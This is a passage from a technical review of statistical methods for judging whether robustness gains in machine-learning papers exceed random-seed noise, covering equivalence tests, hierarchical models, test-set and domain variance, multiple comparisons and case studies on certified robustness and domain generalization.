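The factor for detecting a difference is 15.7, so showing that two methods are within a point of each other takes about 9% more runs than detecting a one-point difference. If the standard deviations differ, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ². With the running example's standard deviations and a one-point margin, the formula gives 270 runs per method.

For small n, Knopov and Shvai replace the normal cut-offs with t cut-offs, and they advise at least five runs even when the formula gives fewer. They checked the formula on the 1,000 image classifiers that differ only in seed. At a margin of 1.73 points, it gives 12 runs per group. Groups of 12 drawn from the collection passed the test 79% of the time, close to the predicted 83%.

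The work began with a failed comparison in which Knopov trained an image model in two ways, twice each, and measured how well it separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the model's score ranks a random unfamiliar image and a random familiar one in the right order. It averaged 0.702 for one method and 0.708 for the other. The new method was more complicated, and Knopov judged that a gain below 0.01 wouldn't justify the extra work.

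The difference of 0.006 was inside that margin, but the equivalence test was not significant (p = 0.33). The 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times the width of the region of practical equivalence. Knopov and Shvai then simulated the experiment using the observed variance. With two runs of each method, the test showed equivalence within 0.01 only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical. Reaching 80% takes 12 runs of each.

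This number depends heavily on the margin. A margin of 0.005 would take 45 runs of each method, and a margin of 0.015 would take six. The figure of 12 also assumes that the true difference is exactly zero. If it were the observed 0.006, 12 runs of each method would give a power of only 36%, and reaching 80% would take about 42. If the true difference is at or beyond the margin, adding runs won't make the test likely to declare equivalence, as intended. All these counts are rough because σ was estimated from only two runs of each method.

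This study averaged AUROC over five collections of unfamiliar images. The new method was 0.028 better on photographs of house numbers and 0.012 worse on one set of indoor and outdoor scenes. Both differences are larger than the margin, although with two runs neither is well established. Two methods that are equally robust on average may therefore differ in their robustness to particular types of shift.

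Some benchmarks are too noisy for any useful claim of equivalence. For BERT on RTE, σ was 6.1 points, so showing equivalence within one point would take 636 runs of each method, and within five points would take 27. On MNLI, σ was 0.2 points, and the minimum of five runs would be enough.

Equivalence tests are also vulnerable to rare failures. Suppose a new method matches its baseline except that one run in ten scores 20 points too low. Its true mean is two points lower, but 59% of sets of five runs will contain no failure. If the other runs vary little, most of those sets will pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin, so the false positive rate will be far above 5%. Knopov and Shvai warn about this case and recommend looking for failed runs first, though a few good runs can't rule out failures. The Bayesian comparison has the same weakness because it also assumes normally distributed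 scores.

### Combining several data sets

Robustness papers usually test a method under several kinds of shift, and the largest observed gain is probably partly due to luck. A hierarchical model corrects for this by analysing all the results together.

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) describes a model with two levels. Each data set i has its own true difference δᵢ, and the observed results scatter around it with a standard deviation specific to that data set. The δᵢ come from a common t distribution, whose mean δ₀ and spread σ₀ the model estimates. A t distribution can have heavier tails than a normal one, so it allows for a few data sets where the difference is unusually large.

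The estimates for individual data sets move towards the common mean. In a simplified version, where every data set has the same known standard error, the estimate is

w × (observed difference on this data set) + (1 − w) × (average difference over all data sets), with w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + SE²).

Suppose a method gains two points on average over many shifts, and its true gains vary between shifts with a standard deviation of two points. On one shift, its measured gain is six points, with a standard error of 2.5 as in the running example. The weight on this measurement is w = 4/(4 + 6.3) = 0.39, so the estimated gain falls from 6 points to 0.39 × 6 + 0.61 × 2 = 3.6. With a smaller standard error, the estimate would stay closer to 6.

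Corani and colleagues prove that this adjustment multiplies the expected squared error, averaged over data sets, by w, so it always reduces that average. In their simulations, it cut the squared error by about half with five data sets and by two thirds with 50. Individual estimates can still get worse. If a method really gains six points on one shift and almost nothing elsewhere, the adjustment makes the estimate for that shift less accurate.

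They also compared the model with the signed-rank test, the usual significance test for results on many data sets. When the true average difference was half a point, inside their one-point margin, the signed-rank test found a significant difference in about 25% of simulations with 50 data sets. The hierarchical model found equivalence in about 40% and never found a difference. But when the true difference was just outside the margin, the model detected it less often than the signed-rank test, and the two had similar power only once the difference exceeded two points.

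The prior can matter even with 54 real data sets. For one pair of classifiers, the model's probability in favour of the better one was 0.87 under one prior for the weight of the tails and 0.95 under another. The 0.95 is the model's probability that a practical advantage is the most likely outcome on a new data set, not the proportion of new data sets that will show that advantage.

Robustness studies need a modified version of the model. The original assumes that the noise on different data sets is independent, but when a study tests the same trained models under every shift, the scores share the noise of the same few runs. Without an extra term for the effect of each run, the model will understate the uncertainty. Its prior also treats the shifts as interchangeable, which is doubtful if a method targets one of them, such as blur.

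### What each approach guarantees

The two approaches often give nearly the same numbers. In the running example, a one-sided Welch's test of whether A's lead exceeds one point gives p = 0.053, and the posterior probability that the lead is one point or less is 0.060. *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) compared a Bayes factor test, the highest density interval rule and a frequentist test in a large simulation of equivalence testing. When all three were adjusted to the same maximum false positive rate, they had almost identical power, and the choice of prior made no visible difference.

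Without it, the rate of wrongly declaring equivalence differed widely between methods. It could exceed 60% with the usual Bayes factor thresholds of 3 or 10, but was far below 5% with the 95% highest density interval. Keeping the Bayes factor's rate at 5% required thresholds between 4 and 196, depending on the prior, the margin and the sample size. The smallest groups had 50 observations, so the close agreement may not extend to five runs.

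Campbell and Gustafson also found that two one-sided tests have little power in small samples, and they recommend a more powerful frequentist test for that case. The version they describe uses a normal approximation, so it would need checking before use on only a handful of runs.

Equivalence tests and posterior probabilities offer different guarantees. An equivalence test at the 5% level limits the worst-case error rate. If the true difference is at or beyond the margin, the test will declare equivalence at most about 5% of the time, provided its assumptions hold. A posterior probability is calibrated on average over the prior. If the true differences across many comparisons followed the prior, A would be better by more than a point in 94% of the comparisons that gave this outcome a probability of 94%.

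The standard prior doesn't describe any real collection of training methods, because it treats a gain of 50 points as just as plausible as a gain of half a point. If most new robustness methods bring small gains, conclusions given a 94% probability under this prior will be right less than 94% of the time. The 81% from the sceptical prior may be closer to the truth, but only if its three points fairly summarise what such methods usually achieve. A researcher who reports a posterior probability from five runs should therefore report it for several priors.

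No calculation can supply the margin. Corani and colleagues call one point of accuracy a sensible default but say that no choice is uniquely correct. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how large a difference would change a decision, such as whether to change clinical practice. Regulators set the margin in advance for drug approval, but in machine learning the researcher who hopes to show equivalence usually chooses it. Even Knopov set the 0.01 margin during the analysis rather than before the experiment.

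When no practical reason suggests a margin, Lakens allows researchers to use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect as the margin. In the running example that would be about nine points, and two methods nine points apart are not equally robust in any useful sense. Knopov and Shvai instead set the margin at the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. Campbell and Gustafson add that defining the margin as a multiple of the observed standard deviation makes the test invalid, because the hypothesis then depends on the data.

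In the running example, widening the margin from one point to two lowers the probability that A is practically better from 94% to 90%. A reader who prefers another margin can't calculate the new probability from the old one, but can compare any margin with the 90% interval of 0.9 to 11.1 points.

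## Which errors do more seeds leave in place?

More runs narrow the interval from Welch's test because seed noise averages out, but they don't reduce errors that are the same in every run. If the test images happen to suit method A, they suit it however many seeds are run. The same is true of settings from one lucky search, or test data from one unusual hospital.

### Seeds and test items

Knopov and Shvai describe a run's score with a two-level model. One level is the trained model's true score on unlimited data, which varies with the seed, and the other is the error from measuring it on a finite test set. If every run had its own fresh test sample, the variance of a score would be

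Var(score) = σ_seed² + v,

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the true score across seeds and v is the average variance from drawing the test items. Averaging n runs would divide both parts by n.

In practice, researchers almost always test every run on the same items. Some items are hard for all models, so they lower both methods' scores and cancel in the difference. Other items are easier for A than for B whatever the seed, and a test set with too many of them inflates A's lead in every run. As the number of runs grows, the observed lead therefore approaches

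true lead + d_A − d_B,

where d_A and d_B are the amounts by which this test set flatters each method. Statisticians call this an interaction between method and items. It doesn't shrink with more runs, and the spread between runs gives no sign of it.

The likely size of this error depends on the number of test images. Suppose we knew, for each image, the share of A's runs and the share of B's runs that classify it correctly, and the difference between these shares had a standard deviation of 0.3 across images. Even with unlimited runs, A's lead on m images would have a standard error of 0.3/√m as an estimate of its lead on new images of the same kind. That is 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 images, but 1.8 points for 287, the size of the new-camera test set in the eye-disease experiment.

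Welch's test on the run scores is still valid for judging which method is better on this test set, which is often all that benchmark users want to know. A claim about new images requires a wider interval.

### Resampling runs and items together

The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues released with their 25 BERT models, extends the ordinary bootstrap to account for noise from both seeds and test items. Each repetition draws seeds and items with replacement, then averages the drawn models' scores on the drawn items. The two training methods being compared always use the same drawn items. In a paired comparison they also use the same drawn seeds, while in an unpaired one each gets its own draw. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure averages over all of them instead of resampling them separately.

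Sellam and colleagues used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Both train BERT on text with swapped pronouns, one from scratch and the other as a short extra stage. The bias score, a correlation over 60 occupations, averaged 0.192 for training from scratch and 0.256 for the extra stage.

| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
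| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The first row is good evidence of a difference on these 60 occupations but much weaker evidence about occupations in general, because 60 is a small sample and 25 more seeds would not add any occupations.

Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works when there are many seeds and many items. Knopov and Shvai tested a very similar version with few runs. They simulated two equally good methods on a shared test set of 2,000 familiar and 2,000 unfamiliar items, scored them by AUROC, and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference of zero.

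When seed variance dominated (σ_seed = 0.01), intervals computed by resampling only the items covered the true difference about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Resampling the runs as well raised coverage to about 84% with two runs per method and to 94–95% with five to eight.

Two runs per method give the bootstrap very little to resample. If test-set noise is negligible, its 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest of the four differences between one of A's scores and one of B's. The interval includes zero only if the two methods' scores overlap, which happens two thirds of the time when the methods are identical. In the simulation, coverage with two runs moved towards this limit as different models' scores on the same items became more correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, coverage was 73% with two runs and only 90% with five.

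The interval can also be too wide. At σ_seed = 0.002 it covered the true difference 98–100% of the time, because resampling two crossed factors counts the noise specific to each combination of run and item about three times. Knopov and Shvai recommend Welch's interval for two or three runs per method and the two-level bootstrap only for more than three. Two or three runs therefore give no dependable interval for claims about new items.

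### Counting dependent scores as independent

The early t-test on TRPO's learning curves counted each run many times, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. In a more extreme example from Krishnamachari, a network simulation records a million packets in a single run, but that run is still one observation of how the network behaves.

As a demonstration, *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) compares two versions of a training penalty in 90 pairs of scores, although many of the pairs are two readings of the same trained run. Treating all 90 as independent overstates the effective sample size about tenfold and makes the difference significant. When the scores are properly grouped, the average difference is the same but is not significant.

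The design effect measures how much information such data lose. If scores come in groups of k and two scores from one group have correlation r, the variance of the overall mean is

1 + (k − 1)r

times what it would be with independent scores. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.675 for eight tasks with 50 seeds each. The design effect is 34.1, so the 400 scores are worth about 11.7 independent ones. By the same formula, five seeds per task would have been worth 10.8 and unlimited seeds 11.9. Forty-five extra seeds per task added almost nothing to what the study could say about tasks in general.

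Fine-tuning runs that share a pretrained model are dependent too. Knopov and Shvai analysed 125 runs from the 25 BERT models, five per model, and found that the correlation between runs from the same model was 0.38 on two tasks and 0.13 on a third. The 125 runs therefore provide about as much information as 50 independent runs on the first two tasks and 80 on the third.

### Four objectives, three seeds, twelve pairs

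*Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (Rai and Kurmi, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters. The paper adds a training penalty that discourages a network's features from depending on exactly where the network directs its attention. It tests this method on PACS, which contains art paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches, and on VLCS, which combines four photo collections. In both, the model trains on three of the four domains and is tested on the fourth.

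One study added a penalty to four existing training objectives and ran each with three seeds. This gave 12 pairs of scores, with and without the penalty, each averaged over the four held-out domains. On PACS the mean gain was 1.38 points, and a paired t-test on the 12 differences gave t = 4.48 and p = 0.0009. The same scores give quite different p-values if we first average them within objectives, seeds or domains.

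| Unit of analysis | Number of units | p-value, PACS | p-value, VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of runs (as published) | 12 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| Seed | 3 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Objective | 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Held-out domain | 4 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The published test supports the claim that seed noise doesn't explain the average gain for these four objectives on these four domains. The test is slightly conservative for that claim because it counts real differences between the objectives as noise. But it assumes that runs of different objectives with the same seed are independent. If they aren't, the seed row is safer, and it still shows a gain on both benchmarks.

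The 12 pairs cover only four objectives, so a claim that the penalty would help a fifth rests on four observations. On VLCS, the three gains for each objective closely resembled each other (a correlation of about 0.74), so the 12 pairs give only about as much information for this claim as five independent pairs would.

The evidence is weakest for performance on new domains, which domain-generalization methods are meant to improve. The mean gain on PACS was 3.7 points for sketches, 1.2 for art paintings and 0.3 for both cartoons and photos, so two thirds of the total came from sketches. If each domain counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.1 to 3.9 points. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the four tests share most of their training data and the four styles are not a random sample of styles.

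### New hospitals need more hospitals

The same problem arises when a paper tests on images from a few hospitals and makes a claim about hospitals in general. Let τ be the standard deviation of A's true lead from one hospital to another, and suppose the study tests every run in all D hospitals. If a run's luck is the same everywhere, the variance of the average lead is

τ²/D + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/n.

More runs reduce only the second term. The table gives the standard error of A's lead, in points, using the variances from the running example (29 and 2.5) and an invented τ of four points.

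| Hospitals | 5 runs per method | 20 runs per method | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Ten hospitals with five runs do about as well as three hospitals with 20 runs. In practice, three hospitals do worse than the table suggests, because the researcher also has to estimate τ. The t cut-off for three observations is 4.30, so even with unlimited runs the 95% interval would typically extend about ten points on either side of the observed lead. The small set of test maps limited the reinforcement-learning study of memory in the same way.

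Some evidence suggests that τ is large in practice. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied prediction models on intensive-care data from many centres. Outside the training hospitals, their method improved performance most where the data were least like the training data, so its average gain depends on which hospitals the study includes. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found a similar pattern for language models solving reasoning problems: interactions between systems and benchmarks were among the largest components of the variance in scores, while repeating a run explained about 1%. Those runs repeated finished models, so the 1% does not measure variation across training seeds.

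The number of domains limits training as well as testing. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on how many domains a learner must train on to do well on unseen ones.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model puts all these sources of variation into one equation. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, explain the two kinds of effect it contains. Fixed effects are for conditions that the study covers completely, such as the two methods it compares. Random effects are for conditions that stand in for a larger population, and the model treats them as draws from a normal distribution. For a robustness study, a suitable model would be

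score = overall mean + method + domain + (method × domain) + run + residual,

with method as a fixed effect and the rest random. The method × domain term has variance because the methods' ranking may change from domain to domain. If the researcher leaves it out, the model treats scores from three hospitals as if they were evidence about all hospitals, and its interval for the method effect is too narrow.

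Hagmann and colleagues test for a difference by fitting the statistical model twice, once with a single mean for both methods and once with separate means, and comparing the fits. Their basic test includes a random effect only for the test sentence, which suits a comparison of finished models. A claim about training methods also needs a random effect for the run, because chance variation in training affects all of a run's scores. *DECoVaC* (2019) had already proposed a mixed model with nested effects for settings, seeds and reruns.

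No statistical model can make up for having too few domains. With three domains, the 95% interval for τ extends from about half to more than six times the estimate, and software may well report a τ of zero. If the domains aren't a plausible sample of anything, it is more honest to treat them as fixed and limit the claim to them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language-model evaluations. More items, prompts or repetitions reduce random error, but the effect of the chosen scoring method remains unless other methods are tried.

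In their worked example, Hagmann and colleagues re-ran a published method for fine-tuning a summarization model. Its best version scored slightly higher than the best baseline. But the method averaged 41.1 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, against 44.2 for the baseline, over the 30 combinations of seeds and settings that the original paper allowed. The seed explained 0.2–0.7% of the variance, while a single setting explained 8–28%. The reversal shows that the method needs tuning, which no number of seeds at the best setting would have revealed. It doesn't show that the method is worse when tuned, because the average includes settings that a careful user would reject after a quick check.

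### One search, many seeds

Researchers usually search for good settings once and then repeat only the final training with several seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the variance this leaves out. On five tasks, they varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. The largest source of variance was the choice of data, which they varied by repeatedly drawing new training and test sets from the same collection. Starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training examples. They also repeated the search for settings 20 times with each of three search methods. On average, the search produced as much variance as the starting weights.

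If every run uses settings from the same search, all of them inherit its good or bad luck. Let V be the variance of one run's score and ρ the correlation between runs that results from the choices they share. The average of k runs then has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV.

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. At ρ = 0.5, the mean of five runs has a variance of 0.6V and the mean of 100 runs has a variance of 0.505V, so the extra 95 runs reduce the variance by only 0.095V. The mean of two fully independent repetitions, each with its own search, would have a variance of 0.5V.

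Bouthillier and colleagues found something close to that example. When they varied only the starting weights, their estimate never became more precise than one from two independent repetitions on any of the five tasks. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, the estimate was as precise as one from 2 to 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. These runs were also faster, with 100 taking 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 independent repetitions. A researcher who can run only one search should therefore at least vary the data order, the augmentation and the split into training and validation data along with the starting weights, which takes no extra compute.

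These results are for ordinary test data. Starting weights may account for a larger share of the variance under distribution shift, because seeds make a larger real difference there. If the shifted test set is fixed, the comparison doesn't need to account for variation from drawing new test sets. The error from running a single hyperparameter search remains in both cases, and it matters most when one method had a more thorough search than the other.

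### Choosing checkpoints on the shifted data

In many training runs, researchers save a checkpoint after every epoch and report the score of one checkpoint. Choosing the one that scores highest on the shifted test set biases the reported score upward. Adding seeds doesn't remove this bias because it affects every run.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the scores of method A's checkpoints fluctuate around a steady level with a standard deviation of three points, and method B's with a standard deviation of one point. Picking the best of ten checkpoints then adds an average of 4.6 points to A's score and 1.5 to B's, giving A a lead of about three points even if it is no more robust. The effect is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring checkpoints are correlated. Applying the same rule to both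 methods removes the bias only if their checkpoints fluctuate equally.

Choosing the checkpoint on held-out data from the training domains is safer, because the reported score is then one that a user without shifted data could expect to get. Rai and Kurmi chose theirs this way when they measured how attention shifts between domains. The chosen checkpoint may not be the best one under shift, however. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, seeds that did better than average on validation data tended to do worse than average on test data in all eight tasks.

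### Testing many methods or many shifts

A paper that tests a method on 15 kinds of image corruption has 15 chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent and the method had no effect, there would be a 54% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. Adding seeds doesn't lower that chance, because each test still has a 5% false positive rate.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, each p-value has to be below 0.01, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% even if the tests are correlated. The stricter level lowers power, so the researcher needs more runs. The last column gives the number of runs each method needs to detect a three-point gain with 80% power when σ = 4. Using t cut-offs adds one to three runs.

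| Tests | Chance of any false positive, uncorrected | Corrected level | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 28 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 42 |
| 15 | 54% | 0.0033 | 51 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0005 | 67 |

The number of runs needed grows slowly with the number of tests, so correcting for multiple tests is usually feasible in a study that can manage 28 runs. With five runs, it is often impractical. An exact permutation test on five runs per method can't give a p-value below 0.008, so no result can be significant after correction once there are seven or more tests. In the running example, even the pooled t-test's p-value of 0.044 would not be significant if just one other shift had been tested, because the threshold would then be 0.025.

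Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction is never less powerful than the original. It compares the smallest of five p-values with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, one result is significant under Bonferroni and three are under Holm.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to include the comparisons a paper doesn't emphasize. Rai and Kurmi report that their penalty also makes results more consistent across seeds, and they highlight four cases among models trained from scratch. In the most extreme case, the standard deviation over three seeds fell from 1.79 to 0.15 points. Taken alone, that ratio has a p-value of about 0.014 if scores are normally distributed. But their tables contain ten such comparisons, and the standard deviation rose in the other six. Multiplying the p-value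 by ten to correct for this gives 0.14.

A claim that A is better under every one of five shifts needs no correction for multiple tests, because all five tests have to succeed and a single false positive can't establish the claim. However, this requirement reduces power. Five independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed only 33% of the time. A researcher can also avoid the correction by choosing one average over all the shifts in advance and testing only that, but the conclusion then applies to the average and not to any single shift.

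## How often do published robustness gains fall within seed noise?

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, by Minh Le and Phuong Cao, comes closest to a count. It surveys 11 papers on provable robustness, and every gain in those papers was smaller than the largest standard deviation across seeds that Le and Cao measured in their own experiments. In other areas, the evidence comes from benchmarks and reruns that each cover a few methods, and it can't be combined into an overall percentage.

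With n runs of each method, the standard error of a gain is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. To judge whether the gain falls within seed noise, we have to compare it with this standard error rather than σ. A gain equal to σ is only 0.7 standard errors with one run of each method, but more than three with 20.

### Certified robustness

A network is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no change up to a given size alters the network's answer. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. The networks in each group differed only in their seed. Le and Cao tried to certify each network's robustness on 100 test images at several values of ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel.

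| Images | ε | Mean share certified (%) | σ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 to 0.0008 (five sizes) | 77.3 to 48.4 | 4.9 to 6.3 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The 11 papers date from 2019 to 2026, and none reports a confidence interval. Le and Cao recorded each paper's largest gain in any experiment. These gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, with a median of 5. Since the largest of them, 9.85, is less than both 28.9 and 11.8, they conclude that the published improvements are unconvincing.

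On the Mars images, this conclusion depends on one of the six perturbation sizes. At the other five, σ was at most 6.3 points, and five of the 11 gains are larger than that. Le and Cao also tested whether the true σ on the Mars images exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest gain, and found p = 0.046. But they used the perturbation size with the highest σ, and correcting for the choice among six sizes raises the p-value to about 0.27. The MNIST result doesn't depend on the choice of perturbation size, because σ was above 20 points at all three sizes.

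The MNIST values are so large partly because the certified share falls steeply as ε grows. It dropped by 59 points between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. At that slope, a σ of 28.9 points means that the size of change a network can withstand typically varies by about 0.001 between seeds, a seventh of 0.007. This is still a real difference between networks, but a much smaller one than a range from almost no certified images to almost all of them suggests.

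Le and Cao also compare the σ of certified robustness with the σ of ordinary accuracy, which was only 0.057 points on MNIST. They stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which left little room for accuracy to differ between runs, though the runs may have trained for different lengths of time.

To test whether the differences between seeds would hold on other images, Le and Cao split the 100 test images into halves and compared each network's scores on the two. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so some seeds did produce more certifiable networks. On the Mars images it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. A correlation of 0.31 implies that real differences between networks account for about 47% of the variance in scores on all 100 images, and the rest depends on which images were in the test set. With only ten networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4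 to 0.8. By Jordan's formula, test-set noise alone can produce a σ of up to 5 points on 100 images, which is close to what Le and Cao measured at most of the Mars sizes. A paper that certifies thousands of images would have much less of this noise.

A more basic problem is that Le and Cao didn't rerun any of the 11 methods. They trained their networks only to classify images correctly, not to be easier to certify. The 11 papers propose ways to improve certified robustness, and σ may be quite different for networks trained with those methods. The certified share also depends on how easily the program can analyse a network. Le and Cao gave the program five minutes per image and didn't count an image as certified if it hadn't found a proof by then, even if no harmful change existed.

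Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, describe one kind of training designed for certification. It uses randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. If the network is right on a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

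radius = (standard deviation of the added noise) × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With noise of 0.25, a network that is right on 84% of copies has a certified radius of 0.25, and one that is right on 98% has a radius of 0.51. Training on noisy images raises p, and so it directly improves the quantity that the certificate measures. Jeong and colleagues go further by asking less of the network on images it finds hard and searching for the most harmful noise on images it finds easy.

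This could make the score more consistent across seeds, because training pushes every run towards the same goal. But the formula magnifies small differences in p when p is close to one. Raising p from 98% to 99.9% increases the radius from 0.51 to 0.77. Only repeated runs of the certified methods can show which effect is larger.

Until someone measures that σ, we can only calculate how many of the 11 gains would be significant at different values of σ. For the table, we treat each gain as a difference between two methods with the same σ and test it at the 5% level.

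| σ of the certified methods (points) | Significant gains with one run of each method | Significant gains with five runs of each method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 11.8 | 0 | 0 |

If σ were 6 points, as on most of the Mars tests, single runs couldn't establish any of these gains. Le and Cao's comparison with σ would then be too lenient, since a difference between two single runs has to exceed 2.77σ to be significant. If σ were half a point, all 11 gains would be significant even with one run per method. The gains are probably somewhat overestimated, because each is the largest in its paper.

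### Texture bias and new domains

Doubts about reported gains in domain generalization go back to DomainBed, a 2020 benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), they found that plain training with carefully tuned settings could match or beat many specialized methods. Plain training pools all the training data and minimizes the average error. The finding is mainly about unequal tuning, which extra seeds can't correct.

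Image classifiers tend to recognize objects by texture, such as fur, more than by shape, so they do badly on drawings and silhouettes. In the *BiasBed* benchmark, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues compare plain training with seven methods meant to reduce this bias, with ten runs of each. They report that none of the seven significantly outperforms plain training on data that truly differ from the training data.

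This doesn't show that the gains were within seed noise, because the test doesn't measure seed noise. It averages each method's ten runs, ranks the eight methods on each data set and compares their average ranks. With six or seven data sets, two methods' average ranks must differ by about four places, out of a possible seven, for the difference to be significant. The test doesn't use the standard deviation between runs, so a thousand runs of each method would have given the same result if the averages had stayed in the same order on each data set.

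Their tables give means and standard deviations over the ten runs, so we can apply the standard-error rule. The table shows each method's gain over plain training in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets. The first four methods alter the training images, and the last three alter the network's internal features.

| Method | Silhouettes | Edge drawings | Sketches | Artistic renderings |
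|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAug (CAE) | 4.0 (1.3) | 12.1 (2.6) | 7.5 (0.9) | 5.0 (0.6) |
| DeepAug (EDSR) | 4.3 (0.9) | 9.1 (1.8) | 5.1 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.2) |
| Debiased | 1.4 (1.2) | 8.2 (1.9) | 4.5 (0.5) | 4.6 (0.2) |
| Stylized | −0.4 (1.2) | 35.8 (1.4) | 14.2 (0.5) | 2.2 (0.2) |
| SagNet | −4.0 (0.9) | 2.7 (1.2) | 3.2 (0.5) | −1.0 (0.2) |
| pAdaIN | −3.5 (1.0) | −0.3 (1.2) | 0.6 (0.4) | −1.4 (0.2) |
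| InfoDrop | 0.5 (1.2) | −3.6 (1.7) | 0.7 (0.7) | −0.1 (0.2) |

Two more data sets contain shifted images, one with images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and one with unusually difficult photographs. Together the six sets give 42 comparisons with plain training. Welch's test with a Bonferroni correction for all 42 gives 20 gains, 7 losses and 15 results that could be noise. Nineteen of the 20 gains come from the four methods that alter the training images. InfoDrop has no clear gain or loss on any of the six sets.

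Seed noise therefore explains few of the apparent gains of the image-altering methods in this benchmark. The ranking test addresses a different claim, that a method would also do better on other data sets, and six or seven sets are too few to establish that. Kalischek and colleagues likewise warn that even a significant result wouldn't show superiority on an unseen domain. A method's effect can differ widely between data sets. The Stylized method, for example, gains 35.8 points on edge drawings and nothing on silhouettes, and loses 18 points on ordinary images.

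The benchmark also shows how the choice of checkpoint could create an apparent gain. When Kalischek and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint on ordinary validation images, pAdaIN scored 22.3% on average on edge drawings and plain training scored 22.6%. Choosing the best checkpoint on the edge drawings themselves raised pAdaIN to 29.0%. A paper that chose checkpoints this way for pAdaIN but not for the baseline would report a spurious gain of 6.4 points.

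### The top of a multimodal benchmark

Dong and colleagues asked whether the DomainBed finding extends to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks in total to compare plain training with eight specialized methods. They report the variation over three seeds for one data set, which shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same actions. They train each model on two of these groups and test it on the third.

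The top three methods were MOOSA at 70.95% (reported standard deviation 1.26 points), SimMMDG at 70.81% (1.13) and MBCD at 70.17% (0.95). Plain training scored 68.93% (1.59). Dong and colleagues conclude that the differences between the leading methods are within seed noise because they are smaller than one standard deviation. The standard-error rule leads to the same conclusion, since MOOSA is ahead of MBCD by 0.86 standard errors and ahead of SimMMDG by 0.14.

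MOOSA's 2.02-point lead over plain training is harder to judge. If we take the reported standard deviations at face value, the standard error is 1.17 points, so the lead is 1.7 standard errors. Welch's 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with both no gain and a gain that would matter a great deal.

But the standard deviations reported for the overall means are probably too large. For both methods, the reported value is the average of the standard deviations for the three target groups, up to rounding. That would be right only if the three groups' scores were perfectly correlated. Each target group needs its own trained network, so the scores are more likely to be nearly independent. In that case, the standard deviation of the mean would be about 0.93 for plain training and 0.76 for MOOSA, and MOOSA's lead would be 2.9 standard errors (p ≈ 0.045). This is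 still weak evidence, because MOOSA is the best of eight specialized methods and correcting for that choice would remove the significance.

The rankings under each seed are more informative about the nine methods as a group. SimMMDG and MOOSA took the first two places under all three seeds, and NEL always came last. The Friedman test, which Kalischek and colleagues also use as a first step, checks whether methods' ranks differ more than expected by chance. For these three rankings, it gives p ≈ 0.005, so the methods do differ on this data set, though three seeds are too few to rank the best ones.

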